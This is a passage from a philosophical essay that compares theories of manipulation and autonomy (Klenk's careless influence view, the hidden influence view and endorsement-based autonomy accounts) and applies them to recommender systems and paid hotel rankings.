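Klenk thinks that rescuing the original theory by adding more norms for the victim to break would make it circular. The politician's voters have broken no ordinary rule of good reasoning, so the theory would need a special one, such as "do not act on insincere influence". Manipulation would then be the attempt to make people break a rule against being manipulated. It is simpler to say that the politician broke a rule herself. Klenk says much the same about the cafeteria manager, who wants people to eat salad and has no wish for them to choose badly, so any poor reasoning about lunch is a side effect. Gorin's own theory also focuses on the influencer. He holds that manipulators break at least one of four norms, one of which requires them to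 be moved by the other person's reasonable ends.

Perhaps no single definition of manipulation will ever fit. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can say exactly where a hill becomes a mountain. Manipulation may likewise have clear cases and doubtful ones at the edges. If manipulative acts have no feature in common, there is no one reason why they are wrong, and one would have to ask separately what is wrong with guilt trips, flattery and paid rankings.

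### Influence chosen because it works

Klenk believes that manipulative acts do have a common feature, and that it is something manipulators lack. He sets out the idea most fully in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2021). With M for the manipulator and S for the other person, M acts manipulatively if and only if

(a) M uses some method to try to get S to do, think or feel something, and

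(b) M does not care whether the method shows S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulative seller who put their reasoning into words would say, "I'm telling you this because I want you to buy, and I would say it even if it told you nothing about why you should." Few sellers think this consciously, but on Klenk's account they can still be manipulative.

Condition (b) concerns only whether the influencer cares that his method reveals reasons to the other person. A car dealer who knows that a car suits the buyer still manipulates her if he appeals to her pride in front of her colleagues without caring whether this shows her anything good about the car. Parents who care very much about their small children's reasons often do the same, because explanations don't work yet. Klenk counts this as manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible.

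In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk compares manipulation to "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. Liars want people to believe something false, while bullshitters do not care whether what they say is true. Similarly, manipulators need not want anyone to reason badly. The word "careless" can mislead, since a manipulator like Shakespeare's Iago plans every step with great care. Klenk now prefers "indifferent".

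The philosopher Marcia Baron had already suggested a similar view, on which manipulators aim to get others to do what they want, with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". Recklessness in her sense is broader than Klenk's condition, because it concerns whether one treats the other person with respect, and showing people reasons is only one way of doing that.

Klenk holds that only the influencer's motives determine whether influence is manipulative. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023), he accepts that trying to show people reasons and failing is not manipulative, and that showing them reasons by accident, while pursuing something else, may be. He sees this as an advantage over the hidden influence view. If manipulation must be hidden, a sales pitch is no longer manipulation once the buyer sees through it, which suggests that the remedy is to teach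 buyers to look harder. Klenk thinks the remedy should target the seller. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this, because their idea of a manipulative practice does not depend on whether a particular buyer notices.

The careless influence view handles several of the awkward cases well. On this view, the politician can manipulate with good arguments, and the cafeteria manager can manipulate for the diners' benefit, provided that each chose the method only because it works. A guilt trip can also count as manipulation even when everyone can see what is happening.

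Cases of pressure are harder for the view, although they were meant to be one of its strengths. The bad cook chose his threat because it gives his wife a reason, and the threat fails if she doesn't see that reason. So he does seem to care whether his method shows her a reason. Jongepier and Klenk argue that threats are useless against someone who cannot grasp reasons, so coercers care about reasons and manipulators do not. They count this clean distinction as an advantage of the view. But then the cook appears to be a coercer, and the view loses one of the cases that motivated it. In his 2021 article, Klenk instead allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation with force added. This lets the cook count as a manipulator but gives up the clean distinction, and it is hard to see how the view could keep both.

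### Commercial design and indifference

Nys and Engelen apply a related idea to business. They use the term "commercial online choice architecture" for any online setting that a private company deliberately designs to sell something or make money in some other way. Ryanair's website is one example. YouTube and Google Maps are others, though their commercial purpose is less noticeable.

Nys and Engelen object to defining manipulation by its psychological methods alone. If manipulation were simply influence that people do not reflect on, every web page would be manipulative, since people click more often on what is higher up whether or not anyone planned it. The definition would also set an impossible standard for ordinary choices. People choose even their spouses partly on hunches, and others rightly respect those choices. Nys and Engelen think the problem arises when someone exploits those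 hunches for their own ends.

This matters for rankings because some option has to come first. A platform might argue that it cannot avoid influencing users, and so does nothing wrong by picking the order that earns it most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

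Nys and Engelen then find that commercial design can work against a customer's autonomy, leave it intact or support it. A gambling site that tempts people who wish they could stop works against their autonomy. A shop that learns that a customer loves running and shows her its own running shoes leaves her autonomy intact, because she values running and needs shoes. A fitness app may support her autonomy by getting her to go on a run she had planned but would otherwise have skipped. In all three cases, Nys and Engelen think the companies respect the customer's autonomy only as far as doing so is profitable. They draw on Baron to argue that this indifference is objectionable even when the customer benefits.

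Jongepier and Klenk infer indifference from commercial purpose too quickly. They reason that designers who mainly want to make money will be drawn to manipulating people without enough regard for their autonomy. That is a fair suspicion, but a hotelier can want a profit and still refuse certain ways of getting it. Jongepier and Klenk have better evidence of indifference in what companies build. If a site wears its users down until they give in, its makers can hardly say that they had the users' autonomy in mind.

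### A ranking chosen because it gets purchases

Klenk himself uses recommender systems as an example. In his view, people use such a system manipulatively when they set it to show whatever holds attention rather than to show users reasons about what to buy or believe. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he points to YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. The system works toward its goal regardless of whether an extremist video gives the viewer a reason to watch it.

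To find out whether a design is manipulative, Klenk suggests asking what its makers would have done in other circumstances. He takes the "Mindful Moments" notifications of Headspace, a meditation app. Would the designers have chosen them even if they had shown users no reason to be mindful? If so, perhaps because notifications get people to open the app more often, the notifications are manipulative. (The article prints "no" as the incriminating answer, but the definition requires "yes".)

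Suppose the manager of a hotel site tests two ways of ordering the listings and keeps the one that brings in more bookings. That order may well help travellers, since people tend to book hotels that suit them. But if the manager would have kept it even if it didn't help them, the help is a by-product, like the politician's good arguments, and the manager has acted manipulatively.

Klenk does not discuss paid rankings specifically. The table extends his view to the cases from the A, B, C example and compares it with the hidden influence view.

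| How the platform ranks | Why it ranks that way | Careless influence view | Hidden influence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| By fit | To show users what suits them | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| By fit | Only because it sells more | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| By fit plus undisclosed payment | Because it earns more | Manipulation | Manipulation, if the platform means payment to go unnoticed |
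| By fit plus payment, with the effect of payment shown beside each option | Because it earns more | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| By predicted clicks | In the mistaken belief that clicks show what suits users | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| By predicted clicks | Because clicks earn more | Manipulation | Depends on what the platform lets users believe |

The two views differ most on the second and fourth rows. In the second, users get exactly the list they expect, with A on top, and nobody has skewed anything. Calling this manipulation is about as convincing as calling the politician manipulative. In the fourth, the platform has told users everything and they can correct for the payment. On the careless influence view, the notice may well show users reasons, but the platform still chose the order because it sells. Disclosure therefore does much less to clear a platform of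 manipulation on Klenk's view than on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's.

Whether a recommender manipulates also depends on what counts as showing someone a reason. A bare list ranks options without explaining the order. On a strict reading, only details such as price, distance and reviews show users reasons, so designers who understood this could never offer a bare list without manipulating users. On a more generous reading, a high place in the list is itself a reason, just as a friend's recommendation is, as long as the option is there because it suits the user. Klenk says we still need to work out what it takes to reveal reasons.

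The generous reading makes better sense of recommender systems. It also matters for the relevance floors described earlier, because if payment decides the order among the options that pass the floor, the user learns nothing from B's place above A about which of them suits her better.

### Is nearly all selling manipulative?

Most sellers choose their methods because they work, so the careless influence view seems to classify nearly everyone in business as a manipulator. Klenk raises this objection and accepts much of it. He replies that "manipulative" need not be a criticism, and that many economic exchanges may be manipulative without being wrong, all things considered. In 2024, discussing generative AI systems, he still described the risk of an overly broad classification as a key challenge.

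The reply is consistent, but it has drawbacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people say that someone manipulated another person, they commonly mean it as moral criticism. Jongepier and Klenk themselves worry that the view may be too far removed from the way people ordinarily talk. If manipulation is often harmless, then showing that a ranking is manipulative does not show that anything is wrong with it, and one needs another theory to say when something is.

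In an older dispute about advertising, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the consumer to a man attacked by demons who make him long for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. The philosopher Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips later collected a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power. Both sides assumed that whether advertising manipulates depends partly on how powerful it is. On Klenk's view it doesn't, because a weak advertisement and an irresistible one are equally manipulative if the advertiser chose both for the same reason. Klenk could still agree with Phillips that most advertisements do little harm.

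Separating the seller's goal from the seller's method can narrow the view, though. Klenk makes this distinction for organisations that explain their algorithms to the public, separating an organisation's reason for explaining itself from its reason for choosing videos over text. If it chooses videos because they help people understand, its choice of method is not manipulative.

The same distinction helps with Adam Smith's butcher, whom Nys and Engelen discuss. Smith observed that people get their dinner because the butcher looks after his own interest, not because he is kind. Both sides get what they want, and either can walk away. Nys and Engelen answer that customers often arrive without fixed preferences, so a clever shop can create the wants it then satisfies. Even so, many sellers who are in business for the money are not indifferent. A butcher, for example, may tell customers honestly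 which cut is tender, and may refuse to switch to a sales pitch that would sell more but give them less information.

A firm that decides by sales figures alone is indifferent by this test, and so is one that ranks purely by engagement. Few real rankings rely on a single measure like this. For instance, a platform may mark down clickbait even if it loses some clicks, perhaps because it cares about its users or because clickbait drives people away in the long run. We can't tell which from its scoring formula alone.

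Indifference is a fault only in someone who ought to care, so it also matters who owes users care. Nobody minds when a bluffing poker player is indifferent to whether she shows her opponents good reasons to fold, but a doctor who talked a patient into an operation in the same spirit would be doing something seriously wrong. Jongepier and Klenk leave open whether careless influence, where there is no duty of care, is a benign form of manipulation or not manipulation at all.

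Recommender systems seem closer to the doctor than to the poker player. A company that heads a list "recommended for you" is offering to help people choose, unlike one that puts up a billboard. Nys and Engelen note that labels such as Netflix's "because you watched" give people the impression that the company is doing them a service. People who accept the service stop searching for themselves, and a company that invites them to do so cannot easily claim that it owes them nothing. The argument is weaker for a site that openly presents its list as a shop window. Like the hidden influence view, it therefore depends on what users may reasonably believe about the list.

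### Four things that make manipulation worse

Whichever definition is right, some features of technology make manipulation more effective, worse, or harder to avoid or contest. Jongepier and Klenk call these aggravating factors and discuss four: personalization, opacity, flow and lack of user control. None of these is necessary for manipulation or enough to show that it has taken place.

Personalization means adapting what people see to what a system has learned about them. It is often welcome, as when Spotify suggests a record someone loves. But the better an influencer knows a person, the more precisely it can tailor its influence to them. Suppose a hotel site has learned that one traveller books in a hurry whenever she sees the words "only one room left". It could put such rooms at the top of her list and nobody else's. Knowing about the method may not protect a person from it. Klenk imagines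 an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more ads for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows why she is seeing them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Jongepier and Klenk also warn against overrating personalization. Propaganda has swayed whole populations with the same message for everyone. Some of the boldest claims for personal targeting come from people who sell it, such as Alexander Nix, then head of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, who boasted in 2016 that his firm no longer had to guess which messages would appeal to whom. Researchers find the effect hard to measure and sometimes doubt that it is large. Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, goes further and argues that personalized and generic advertising are morally on a par, because the main reasons for thinking personalized advertising a greater affront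 to autonomy are unpersuasive. The warning applies to paid rankings, because a platform can boost the same hotel for every traveller without using personal profiles.

Opacity helps manipulators, since a trick rarely works as well on people who can see how it is done. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that both sides in the dispute over hiddenness could agree on this. They also distinguish several meanings of "transparency". A company may publish its methods on a page that is hard to find, as a booking site might do with its commissions, or it may keep telling its users about them, as the messaging app Signal does. Users may also stop thinking about what they know while they are absorbed in a feed.

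Jongepier and Klenk call this absorption flow. Designers work hard to make products smooth to use, and users like that, but smoothness also removes the moments at which people might stop and decide. When Netflix starts the next episode automatically, the viewer has to act to stop watching but not to continue. Some researchers have begun to study whether a little deliberate friction would help, such as a pause in which viewers could ask themselves whether they want another video.

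The last factor is lack of user control. People can seldom change what a recommender system aims at or what it assumes about them, and often their only alternative is to give up the service. In 2022, Jongepier and Klenk imagined feeds that would let people ask for news from outside their usual circle, but doubted that commercial companies would offer this. X's "Following" feed is a modest example of such a choice. With more control, users could correct their profiles and get better recommendations, but they would also give the platform a more accurate picture of their weaknesses. Still, people who cannot get rid of an unwanted recommendation may see it so often that they start to want the product.

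Since the same four features appear in harmless and even admirable products, Jongepier and Klenk advise also looking at the organisation behind them. They worry less about a smooth and rather opaque health app from a non-profit than about the same qualities in a firm like Cambridge Analytica. They would look at how an organisation makes its money, its terms and conditions, and how quickly it acts when shown to have violated its own values. They concede that an organisation's real values are notoriously hard to discover, and that those of a fast-growing company tend to change.

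## Autonomy views: when a recommendation overrides what the user wants

The hidden influence and careless influence views define manipulation by what a platform means to hide or does not care about, which outsiders can seldom observe. Autonomy views focus instead on whether a recommendation leaves the user in charge of her own choices. Bonicalzi and colleagues, who take this approach, think that people influence one another all the time, mostly without harm, so a recommender system threatens a user's autonomy only when it overrides what she wants or how she reasons.

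### Influence is normal

If autonomy required freedom from all outside influence, nobody would be autonomous. People get their tastes from parents, friends and what local shops sell. Bonicalzi and colleagues draw on a large body of psychology to argue that even trivial features of a situation can affect what someone chooses. They acknowledge that researchers dispute many of the individual findings, but the argument relies only on the claim that no one chooses in isolation. According to *Autonomy, ethical* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an autonomous person need not be the ultimate source of her desires and values, as long as she can assess them critically.

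Changing what someone does is therefore not enough to make a recommendation wrong. Suppose a traveller who has never thought of visiting Ghent sees it on a booking site and spends a week there. The site influenced her much as a friend's holiday stories might have, and she was free to consider the idea and drop it. Even if she gave up a trip to Bruges that she would otherwise have taken, that is no cause for concern.

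According to Bonicalzi and colleagues, a recommender system becomes a problem when it overrides people's needs instead of helping to meet them, especially through manipulation or deceit. The system can get people to act on motives that they would not have endorsed with enough time and attention to think, or that they later regret endorsing. It can also bypass their thinking altogether. Users may notice this only afterwards, when they realise they have spent hours on TikTok or bought an extra set of garden tools.

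Taken literally, the condition about time and attention is too strict. If people thought at length about everything they bought, few would endorse all of it, even the things they found without help. A fairer test would compare the user's choice with the one they would have made, in the same hurry, from a list ranked by how well each item suits them.

### A capacity and a right

Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish descriptive autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from normative autonomy, the right to be treated as a person who makes informed decisions and not as an exploitable consumer. People have the right because they generally have the capacity, but they keep the right even when something impairs the capacity. For example, a false news story may prevent a reader from making an informed decision, though she is still entitled to make one. The right can also be violated without harm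 to the capacity. A shopping site built to mislead its customers violates their right even if the experienced ones know its tricks and choose well.

A failed attempt at manipulation can therefore still wrong the user. Bonicalzi and colleagues give the example of clickbait and phishing scams, which many people have learned to avoid. They think it is enough that the design could have worked by tricking people. Milano and colleagues make a similar point about risk by comparison with a doctor, who wrongs a patient by treating them negligently even if the patient recovers. On the hidden influence view, a failed attempt is at most a manipulative practice. The right to be treated as a decision-maker explains why someone who wasn't fooled can still complain.

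It also gives the user in the A, B, C example a complaint when undisclosed payment has a weight of 0.5. She still sees A first and loses nothing. But if A's fit had been just 0.03 lower, payment would have put B first even though A still suited her better. The platform weighed a seller's payment against her interests without telling her, and the payment happened not to change which item came first. Her complaint is slight, and it is more about the platform's policy than about the list she saw.

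### Endorsement and responsiveness to reasons

Philosophers disagree about what the capacity for autonomy consists of. Some hold that people act autonomously when they act on motives they endorse. The best-known version of this view comes from Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished two orders of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette or watch another video. A second-order desire is about a first-order one, as when a smoker wishes he did not want to smoke. If he also wants a particular desire to move him to act, he has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

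Lecture notes from MIT explain the idea with two drug addicts. One wants the drug but also wants not to want it, and his craving is too strong for him, so he does not have the will he wants. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", does not care whether his craving wins. Later philosophers in this tradition have replaced Frankfurt's higher-order desires with judgements about what is worth doing, or with long-term plans.

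Others hold that people act autonomously when they can recognise the reasons for and against an action and respond to them. On this view, someone can fully endorse what they do and still not be autonomous. The philosopher Susan Wolf's example is JoJo, a dictator's son who grew up admiring his father's cruelty and wholeheartedly imitates it.

Bonicalzi and colleagues describe a weakness in each account. If autonomy requires only endorsing one's motives, then an addict who is glad to be addicted is autonomous, and so is someone whose values another person has implanted. Theories about reasons can exclude such cases by looking at how a person came to be that way, but then they need a principled way to distinguish influences that destroy autonomy from the ordinary ones everybody undergoes. Bonicalzi and colleagues do not choose between the accounts, and think that outside these unusual cases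 autonomy involves both endorsing one's motives and responding to reasons.

Recommender systems can interfere with people's ability to act on desires they endorse or to respond to reasons. Someone who keeps watching videos until two in the morning may know she has good reasons to go to bed and still act on a desire she wishes she did not have. A traveller who books a boosted hotel may be happy with her motives, but she cannot respond to reasons in favour of a hotel that other hotels' boosts have pushed too far down the list for her to see. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that both kinds of theory focus on what goes on inside a person and tend to overlook the opportunities their surroundings offer.

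### Why third-party goals pull recommendations away from users

Most recommender systems serve someone else's interests as well as the user's. Bonicalzi and colleagues list increasing sales, creating new needs and raising engagement among the aims that may conflict with what users want now or in the long run. They add that buyers and sellers on the same site may want different things from a sale. They do not explain in detail how these conflicts arise, but the mechanism is the same as in the A, B, C example. Nothing ensures that the option that fits the user best also pays the platform the most, and payment could displace A, the best fit, only because A paid less than the others.

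A system can also change what the user wants to suit the business. Strictly speaking, a recommendation predicts what someone will like, whereas persuasive technology tries to make them like it. Bonicalzi and colleagues report that designers have begun to combine the two, for instance by adding persuasive messages that make people more likely to choose a sponsored product. A prediction can come true because the system identified the user's preferences correctly or because it changed them, and sales figures do not show which.

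Over time, such changes can affect how people see themselves. A music service that classes someone as a jazz listener plays her more jazz, and the record of her listening then reinforces the label. She may come to think of herself as a jazz fan even though jazz had never mattered much to her. Friends and schools shape people in the same way, so there is nothing sinister in this. Bonicalzi and colleagues become seriously concerned when a system repeatedly exploits common weaknesses to steer users towards options that reflect a third party's interests more than anything the users consider central to who they are.

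### How recommendations help people choose

Bonicalzi and colleagues do not think people would be better off without recommender systems. A filter relieves choice overload, so someone with one free evening can give proper thought to a few films, which makes her more responsive to reasons. If the films match her considered tastes, the filter also helps her act on motives she endorses.

They reject the idea that an autonomous person works everything out alone. Knowing when to defer to a reliable source is part of thinking well, so a system that selects trustworthy material for people who are short of time can support their autonomy. A good recommendation can also broaden someone's interests. It may even correct her picture of herself, since people often deceive themselves about what they like. For example, a man who thinks of himself as a reader of serious history may learn from a list full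 of detective novels that his tastes differ from what he thought.

Serving the user can also be profitable. Bonicalzi and colleagues observe that giving reasons for suggestions often benefits a recommender system, because people trust recommendations more when the system seems transparent to them. But all these benefits depend on the suggestions being suited to the user. A traveller who can't inspect four hundred hotels is sensible to rely on a list, but she is also the least able to notice that payment has changed it.

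### What a click does not show

Brown is less confident that recommendations match what people want on reflection, even when nobody pays for placement. He writes about authenticity, or being true to oneself, which he thinks partly means acting on desires one endorses. He describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would much rather be a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she does not endorse that desire, and anyone who judged her by her behaviour would conclude that she loved the law.

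The economist Amartya Sen made this point about behaviour in the 1970s. An observer cannot tell whether a person lighting a cigarette is enjoying a well-earned treat or feeling ashamed of having bought another packet. Brown applies the point to someone who scrolls past one video and then spends twelve seconds on the next. She may like such videos and want more of them. The video may have caught her eye although she considers it a waste of time, or she may have watched because she hated it. She may not have been watching at all, because her husband had started talking to her. The system records twelve seconds in every case and is likely to show her more of the same.

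Brown concludes that systems which learn mainly from clicks and viewing time frustrate people's second-order desires by design. In Frankfurt's terms, they treat every user as a wanton, someone who has conflicting desires but no view about which to act on. This objection does not depend on anyone intending to hide something from users or exploit them.

His best evidence that people have such views comes from an experiment in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their own phone use that were hard to override. Although participants got no reward for it, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is good evidence of a gap between what people do and what they want to do. It also suggests that the gap is moderate, since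 most of the screen time remained after people had the means to cut it. The experiment did not measure how much of the gap is due to recommendations.

Brown slightly overstates his case when he says that second-order desires cannot be inferred from behaviour, because some behaviour follows reflection. A cancelled booking is at least weak evidence that someone thought again, and setting a screen-time limit shows a good deal about which desires a person wants to act on. A platform could give such signals more weight, but it has little reason to if it earns money from each minute of viewing.

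### Learning about oneself from a feed

People do not always know what they would want on reflection, and Brown thinks recommendations can help them find out. The BBC journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix was suggesting more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and that Spotify had offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". This led her to realise she was bisexual. Brown compares such recommendations to advice from friends, who often see something in us that we have missed.

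The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to this kind of reliance on algorithms because he thinks people who use software to find out what they feel have given up responsibility for making up their own minds. His example is Amazon's Halo, a wristband that guessed its wearer's mood from her tone of voice. It would be odd to announce that you are angry on the basis of a wristband reading. Brown agrees about the wristband but thinks House did something different, because she treated the recommendations as raising a question and then answered it herself.

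Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because of the part of London she lives in rather than anything she did, so she may have changed her life to get rid of a trait she doesn't have.

Payment makes this mistake easier to make. If a label has accepted a lower royalty to have a song played more often, a recommendation that a listener takes as a clue to her own taste partly reflects the label's marketing plan. Brown does not discuss this case, but his argument applies to it. People can learn about themselves from a recommendation only if they know roughly why they received it.

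### Control and explanation

Brown therefore wants recommender systems that users can control and that explain their recommendations. Platforms could ask people what they would like to see, let them request changes in ordinary language, or let them plug in an outside service that ranks the feed by other rules. "People like you enjoyed this" would not be enough of an explanation, because Farah needs to know whether "like you" refers to what she reads or where she lives, and how much each counts. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), a paper on the ethics of recommender systems, also recommends letting people choose between ranking systems, and suggests adding some variety and randomness so that they are not confined to what an algorithm has already selected for them.

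Many users ignore the controls they already have. Brown replies that this finding concerns small adjustments such as "see fewer posts like this", and that people might use better controls. Milano and colleagues object more fundamentally that controls can shift responsibility from the platform to users, who must then protect themselves, and that those who understand the technology best will end up best protected.

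Bonicalzi and colleagues warn that an explanation simple enough for users may be a satisfying story that does not describe what the system did. Brown sees a conflict between control and self-discovery, because if House had chosen every playlist in advance, she would probably never have come across the one that made her think. He suggests that a system could tell users what groups it has placed them in and ask if they want more of what those groups enjoy, which would keep the surprise and leave the decision to the user.

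### When the system has shaped the endorsement

Endorsement is a less reliable test of autonomy if recommendations can change what people endorse. The jazz listener may now sincerely want to be a jazz fan. But if the same system produced both this second-order desire and her first-order desire to listen to jazz, their agreement is weak evidence of autonomy.

Klenk and Hancock (2019) turn this worry into a general argument in *Autonomy and online manipulation*. Whenever someone endorses an action, we can ask how she came to endorse it, then whether she endorses those grounds, and so on without end. Manipulation could have occurred at any step. If a theory required every step to be free of manipulation, nobody would count as autonomous. Klenk and Hancock therefore think any workable theory must count some manipulated people as autonomous.

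A defender of the endorsement test can stop the regress by asking only whether the person would still endorse the desire after learning how she got it. The jazz listener might learn about the feedback loop and go on enjoying the music. Someone who learned that a site had detected when she felt lonely and got her into the habit of shopping at those times would probably be less accepting. The test can still fail for people who were thoroughly indoctrinated, because they may also have been taught to approve of the indoctrination.

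Time away from the system would provide another check. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) studies people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their preferences from drifting. It draws on a psychological theory that opinions tend to return to a baseline after a temporary change, so people who consume less recommended content should be able to recover their earlier preferences. If a taste disappears after a month without recommendations, that is some reason to doubt that it was ever the user's own. It isn't conclusive, because a child who stops piano lessons may also lose interest in the piano, and we don't usually conclude that her earlier enthusiasm was fake.

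Undisclosed payment raises a simpler problem, because a user's satisfaction with a hotel does not show that she endorses the ranking that led her to it. Suppose the user in the A, B, C example takes B, enjoys her stay, and says she would book it again. She chose B believing that it came first because it suited her best, and she knows nothing about A. We can ask whether she still wants B once she knows about the payment, as experimenters do when they let people revise their choices after a debriefing. We can also ask whether she accepts having been steered this way. She might well answer yes to the first question, since the loss is only 0.06, and no to the second.

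The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and so does not undermine their autonomy. By this reasoning, the traveller may have kept her autonomy, because she pursued her own goals and reasoned sensibly from what she knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply to this kind of argument, which is that false beliefs about how to reach their goals make people less able to reach them. This is plausibly a loss of autonomy even if their values and ability to reason are unaffected. The traveller wants the hotel that suits her best, and her false belief about the list makes her less likely to find it.

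### Can someone be manipulated and still autonomous?

Susser and colleagues argue that online technologies influence people manipulatively and therefore undermine their autonomy. Klenk and Hancock object to this inference. In their view, manipulation may often accompany a loss of autonomy, but it does not do so by definition, so researchers who want to show that a technology reduces autonomy have to test for it.

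Klenk and Hancock support this with an imaginary app called Breakthrough. Its creator, Johannes, values autonomy above all else and wants to free people from social convention. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where other people's expectations may have influenced them, and prompts them to reconsider. One user, Cordula, uses it constantly. She drops several old friends, whom she now thinks she saw only out of habit, and trains for a triathlon. She responds well to reasons and endorses everything she does, so she has the capacity for autonomy on both accounts. Yet Klenk and Hancock feel that the app has an overpowering and illegitimate influence on her and manipulates her.

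The example does not work very well. Cordula knows what the app is for and uses it for that purpose, so she is not manipulated on the hidden influence view unless Johannes is concealing something. She is not manipulated under Klenk's own later definition either, because Johannes built the app to show people reasons. Her life may seem wrong because she depends too much on the app, or because she has treated her friends badly.

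A better example is the politician who wins votes with good environmental arguments she does not believe in. Her voters think clearly and act on values they hold, so if she manipulates them, she does so without reducing their capacity for autonomy. This fits the careless influence view, which considers only the influencer's attitude. It would be surprising on the hidden influence view, because people cannot endorse an influence they do not know about. Whether manipulation must reduce autonomy therefore depends largely on which definition of manipulation one has already accepted.

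One defense of the autonomy view is that manipulation can reduce a person's autonomy at the time even if it increases her autonomy overall. For example, a teacher might manipulate a student into taking a course that later gives her more choices and makes her better at examining her own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the student may still have been less autonomous when she signed up, which would explain why honest persuasion would have been better.

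Bonicalzi and colleagues' distinction between the capacity for autonomy and the right to it provides a more general reply to Klenk and Hancock. They show at most that manipulation can leave the capacity undamaged, but manipulation may still violate the right. The philosopher Massimo Renzo explains how this happens. Manipulators leave people able to respond to reasons and use that ability for their own ends. If a booking site secretly sells places on its list of hotels, it uses the careful reasoning of travellers who choose from that list to fill its partners' rooms. Sophie Gibert, another philosopher, also separates the wrong of manipulation from any loss of capacity. She argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, such as a right against interference.

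Anyone who objects to paid rankings on autonomy grounds has to say which right they violate. Users have no general right to see the best hotel first, just as a shop may put whatever it likes in its window. A right not to be misled about what a list is for is easier to defend. Undisclosed payment for placement in a list headed "recommended for you" would violate that right even if the user liked the hotel she booked.

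## Whether an inaccurate prediction can manipulate or only a deliberate skew

A list headed "recommended for you" misleads people whenever its order does not reflect what suits them, whether the cause is an honest mistake or a payment. In the A, B, C example, the mistake and the payment each put B first and leave the user 0.06 worse off. Many people would still say that only the paid ranking could be manipulation, because someone deliberately put B first. Most philosophers think a manipulator must intend something but disagree about what, and a few now doubt that manipulation requires any intention.

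### What a manipulator has to intend

Jongepier and Klenk distinguish a specific requirement for manipulation from a general one, which is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions and act on them. People can do this, and perhaps companies can too. If a recommender system cannot, it cannot manipulate anyone, although it may make manipulation by a person or company more effective.

The specific requirement is that the manipulator must have a particular intention. In its most demanding form, he must intend to manipulate. Noggle requires the intention that another person fall short of some ideal, for example by believing something false. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require the intention that the influence stay hidden. Klenk requires only that the manipulator be trying to get someone to do, think or feel something. He can therefore say that his account explains unintentional manipulation,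 because on his account people can manipulate without intending to manipulate, although they must still be trying to influence someone.

Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires intention. Her example is someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but says she didn't mean to, didn't realise she was doing it, and would never have done it had she known. Baron thinks this apology sounds strange because it implies that people can manipulate unintentionally.

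Part of the apology does make sense. People say "I can see now that I was being manipulative", which admits that they did not see it before. Baron can accept this. *Manipulative machines* (Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson 2022), a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's collection, explains that on her view a manipulator must intend to get someone to do something, and must show too little concern for that person as someone who makes their own decisions. The manipulator need not think of this as manipulation. But it would make no sense to apologise for manipulating a friend you had never tried to influence.

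Kate Manne relaxes the requirement further. She describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan has no conscious wish to do so. Manne thinks Joan is still manipulating them. She also discusses Neal, a character in a David Foster Wallace story, who tries hard not to manipulate people but keeps doing it.

Manne's unwitting manipulators still have motives. She is inclined to think that Joan unconsciously wants her relatives to feel guilty, and says that without an aim like that the presents would probably not be manipulative, even if the relatives felt manipulated. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a philosophy paper about well-meaning meddlers such as the heroine of the film *Amélie*, similarly argues that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but that people can act intentionally without deliberating first or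 understanding their own reasons.

Manne's argument therefore does not imply that honest errors are manipulation. If engineers underestimate how well a hotel suits someone because few similar guests have stayed there, no hidden wish caused the mistake. But her argument does matter for companies that are less innocent than they believe. Much like Joan, a team may sincerely think it is just too busy to fix the errors that make money, even though it always finds time to fix the ones that lose money.

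Jongepier and Klenk report an argument from blame for the general requirement. Manipulation always seems to be a reason for blame or praise, and we usually blame or praise only those who can form intentions. The argument does not support the specific requirement, because we often blame people for what they did not intend, as when a driver hits a cyclist while reading a text message. It also assumes that nobody can be manipulated unless there is a manipulator to blame, and those who think machines can manipulate deny this.

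### Manipulation without a mind behind it

Pepp and her co-authors ask whether machines can manipulate people, and they want to answer without first settling whether machines can have intentions. They begin with definitions of manipulation that describe only the influence. Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically against her own interest. Barnhill leaves open whether the manipulator must intend this. Allen Wood goes further and argues that the free market and the institution of advertising manipulate people, although neither has a mind.

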